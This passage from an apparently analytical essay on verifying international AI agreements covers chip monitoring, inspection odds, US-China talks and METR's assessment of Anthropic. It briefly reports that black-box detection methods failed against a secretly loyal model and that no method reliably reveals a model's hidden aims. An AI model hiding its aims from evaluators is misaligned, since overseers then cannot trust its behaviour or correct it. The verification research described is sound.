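None of Wasil and colleagues' methods gives evidence about hidden aims, and methods that do can also share a weakness. Lamerton and Roger's five black-box methods all relied on the answers of a secretly loyal model, and all did badly against it. Adding a sixth method of that kind might help very little.

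### Could states rely on such evidence?

Larkfield's own government could pass a law forcing the developer to admit inspectors. A foreign government would need an agreement, and researchers disagree about whether the available evidence could support one. Panda and McKeon say writers on AI often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks programs within a country, whereas states check each other under arms control treaties. Checks between states can be very intrusive, as with the 1987 missile treaty, or entirely remote, as with the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

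*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) finds that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Verifying some agreements would require only existing hardware, while verifying others would require major investment. With serious effort, states could probably verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years.

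This plan relies heavily on participation. Koopmanschap and Barten count nine kinds of measure for controlling known facilities, such as inspectors, cameras and advance approval of training runs, and the host government would have to accept most of them. Five other kinds help to find hidden facilities, but some of these, such as flights through the country's airspace, also need consent.

Baker and colleagues address the problem of shared failure well, because their six layers of verification work in different ways. A flaw in a chip's security features would not disable a sensor on its power cable or stop an engineer from reporting a secret project. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several unrelated checks at once. However, three of the layers depend on devices inside the state's data centers, which the state would have to let inspectors install or examine. The layers that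 rely on people need less consent, but a state can make it very dangerous for them to talk.

*An International Agreement* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the simplest way of dealing with doubt about what chips are doing. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would gather AI chips into monitored facilities. If inspectors couldn't establish what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. It is much easier to verify that a chip is off than to verify the purpose of a calculation.

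The proposal also requires the most participation, because both powers would have to open almost all their AI computing to inspection. But it includes ways to pressure countries that stay out, such as export controls on chips and chip-making equipment and limits on their use of the coalition's cloud services.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that such a system could control the chips it knows about and track new ones. They worry about chips that already exist when the agreement begins. If a state leaves some out of its declaration and nobody finds them, inspectors see only the computing that states choose to show. The search for these chips would be needed only once if every new chip went straight to a monitored site. But it gets harder the longer states wait, because better algorithms and hardware let ever smaller sites do the forbidden work. They also leave open how the United States and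 China would check each other's enforcement, and concede that legal and commercial obstacles may matter before technical ones do.

Daley considers a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size but could continue developing AI. Each would gain early warning of the other's progress. Both would want this only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected to win a lasting advantage would give up some of it by joining, and better verification can't make a country want restraint. Daley also argues that solving one problem can worsen another, since limits on access can leave doubts that domestic opponents use to demand more access.

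The acceptable level of doubt is a political choice, as it was in 1963, when test-ban negotiators disagreed over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Suppose that sensors detected 20 unexplained tremors a year, that one of them was a secret nuclear test, and that inspectors chose at random which to visit. They would have a 15% chance of catching the test with three visits and a 35% chance with seven. If the cheating continued at one secret test a year for five years, their chances of catching at least one would be 56% and 88%, respectively.

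A government that feared a single undetected test would reject both numbers, while one that worried only about a long series of tests might accept seven, or even three. Governments can't determine from the calculation which position is right. Each extra visit would also have given the inspecting side another chance to spy. Governments would have to make a similar choice about hidden data centers, for example whether to accept a suspicion of 8% or 18%.

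Panda and McKeon say politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification, and they expect the same for AI. They warn against planning around worst cases, which are hard to dismiss when the stakes are high. They still want experts to do the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, so it is ready if the politics change.

Researchers from China and the West have begun some of this work together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from the Safe AI Forum, examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that each side can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, but cautions that the mechanisms in all three vary in maturity and need more research and testing before both countries could accept them.

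*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* similarly recommends agreeing on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check while weights and customer data stay secret. Larkfield's claims about its training run and its promised tests would fit this approach, but its claim about hidden aims would not, because nobody knows how to turn it into something inspectors could check.

The two governments have not reached that point. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 they agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system depends on each side reporting honestly, so it wouldn't verify anything by itself. Asia Society, in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, expects the talks to take at least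 a year or two and to produce flexible arrangements instead of a single treaty. It adds that Beijing still has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, so even a willing Chinese government would first have to decide who should do the checking.

### What cooperation buys

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much more outsiders can learn when a developer cooperates. A small team spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

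METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

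With similar access to Larkfield, evaluators could look for signs of a stronger internal model in its performance data, compare its largest training run with its compute records, and ask staff which tests they had run. These checks would not be proof if Larkfield wanted to deceive the evaluators, because most of the evidence would come from Larkfield. Even at Anthropic, METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

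A developer can also cooperate selectively. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026, two months before METR published its assessment, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

Anthropic's redactions left the public with much less information than METR had. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of what the missing evidence means.

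Britain's Parliament has not seen the missing evidence either. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4 because the material was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

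Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial secrecy may justify withholding material from publication, but not from a committee that agrees to keep it confidential. Commercial harm alone would be a weaker reason for refusing this narrower request, although Anthropic might still fear a leak. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the company for the full report.

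Anthropic's cooperation has produced less evidence about hidden aims. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's case that risks from misalignment were under control. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback did not change their conclusions. Future reviewers may get more access, but they will also need a reliable way to determine a model's aims from the evidence.
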